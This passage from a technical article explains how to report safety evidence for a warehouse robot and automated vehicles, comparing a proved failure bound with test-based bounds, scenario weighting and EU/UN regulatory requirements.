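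A count below the threshold is much weaker evidence. If the true failure probability were 6%, which is above the bound, 400 rollouts would reveal a conflict only 23% of the time. At 8%, they would reveal one about 79% of the time.

The failure rate of the model used in the proof gives a more sensitive check. That rate was about 0.3% in simulation, so the engineers should expect one or two violations in 400 real rollouts. Twelve violations would be a rate of 3%, which is below the proved bound of 5%, but if the model were accurate, the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in 100 million. The bound might still be true, but the proof would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

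A single rollout can also refute the Gaussian model of slip, even if the robot never comes near a shelf. With a standard deviation of about 4 mm, a largest slip of 16 mm in 40,000 steps is unremarkable, but a slip of 6 cm would be 15 standard deviations.

### What the rules for driverless vehicles ask for

Vehicle regulators ask for much of this information but are less precise about the statistics. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets out what a manufacturer must submit to get an automated driving system approved. The original form has separate entries for acceptance criteria, results, "uncertainty of the results" and the software's identification. The manufacturer has to meet an overall safety target and also show acceptable risk in each safety-relevant scenario, so a low average risk is not enough.

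A footnote suggests a criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation but gives no confidence level. The confidence level matters because showing that rate by testing takes 30 million hours without a fatality at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules leave more to the manufacturer. They require a safety case but do not prescribe fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An October working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes evidence generation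 among the items that still need further consideration.

A safety case can include both kinds of bound. In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, a claim can rest on a calculation or proof, or on evidence such as test results, and in either case a "side claim" has to justify the step. For the warehouse robot, the proof's side claim would be that the slip model describes the real floor.

Statistical guidance for scenario-based testing, which puts vehicles through selected hazardous situations, is less settled. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice has no sound rule for when to stop and no estimate of the risk that remains. Covering every type of scenario does not supply one. They propose reporting the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation:

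$$p = \sum_i p_i\,w_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability in scenarios of type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share of operation. If a car fails 8 of 100 tests in a type that makes up 0.5% of its driving, the estimated contribution to $p$ is 0.04%. Without the weights, a reader cannot get from a pass rate to a risk.

The paper's worked example also shows how simulation can make a report look too precise. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The engineers improve the simulator until it passes a test of agreement with the road data, then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give an interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate. This interval describes the simulator and excludes the rate observed on the road, while the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. According to the paper, combining the two sources properly needs further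 work, so for now the road and simulation counts belong on separate lines.

### One headline number or two

Buyers and regulators often want a single figure, and there are three ways to provide one or decline to.

The smaller bound can be the headline figure with no correction for the choice, provided both bounds limit the same $p$ and the model is right. The proved bound then holds, so the smaller bound is wrong only when the test-based bound is wrong, and it keeps the test's 95% confidence (94% for the warehouse robot, whose slip limit adds a 1% chance of error). This confidence depends on the assumptions behind both bounds. If either the model or the test is too optimistic, the bound based on it is likely to be the smaller one and so become the headline figure. A cautious reader could take the larger bound instead, which still limits the average risk if only one of the two sources is sound.

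Giving both figures is useful because they have different weaknesses and often cover different things. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the doubt that comes from a statistical technique from the doubt about whether an assumption is true, and ask for an explicit justification before anyone combines them. With a single combined number, a reader who learns that an assumption is false, for example because the floor is sometimes wet, cannot tell how much of the claim to discard. The drawback of giving both is that readers must weigh the evidence themselves, usually knowing less about it than the engineers do, and can quote whichever figure suits them.

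A decision-maker needs the probability of a violation given everything known, and a combined posterior provides it. But Zhao and colleagues note in the same 2025 paper that various standards require frequentist confidence in a bound, so a posterior alone may not satisfy an assessor.

For the warehouse robot, combining the proof and the test in a posterior adds almost nothing. With a uniform prior, the test gives a 95% bound of 1.18%. Suppose we reflect the proof by placing 90% of the prior probability below 5%, spread evenly. The bound is still 1.18%, because the test has already ruled out nearly all values above 5%.

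It is usually better to report both bounds, stating each one's conditions in the same sentence as the bound. A posterior is a useful third result when the proved bound is far below the lowest bound the tests can establish, if the authors show how the posterior changes with their confidence in the model.
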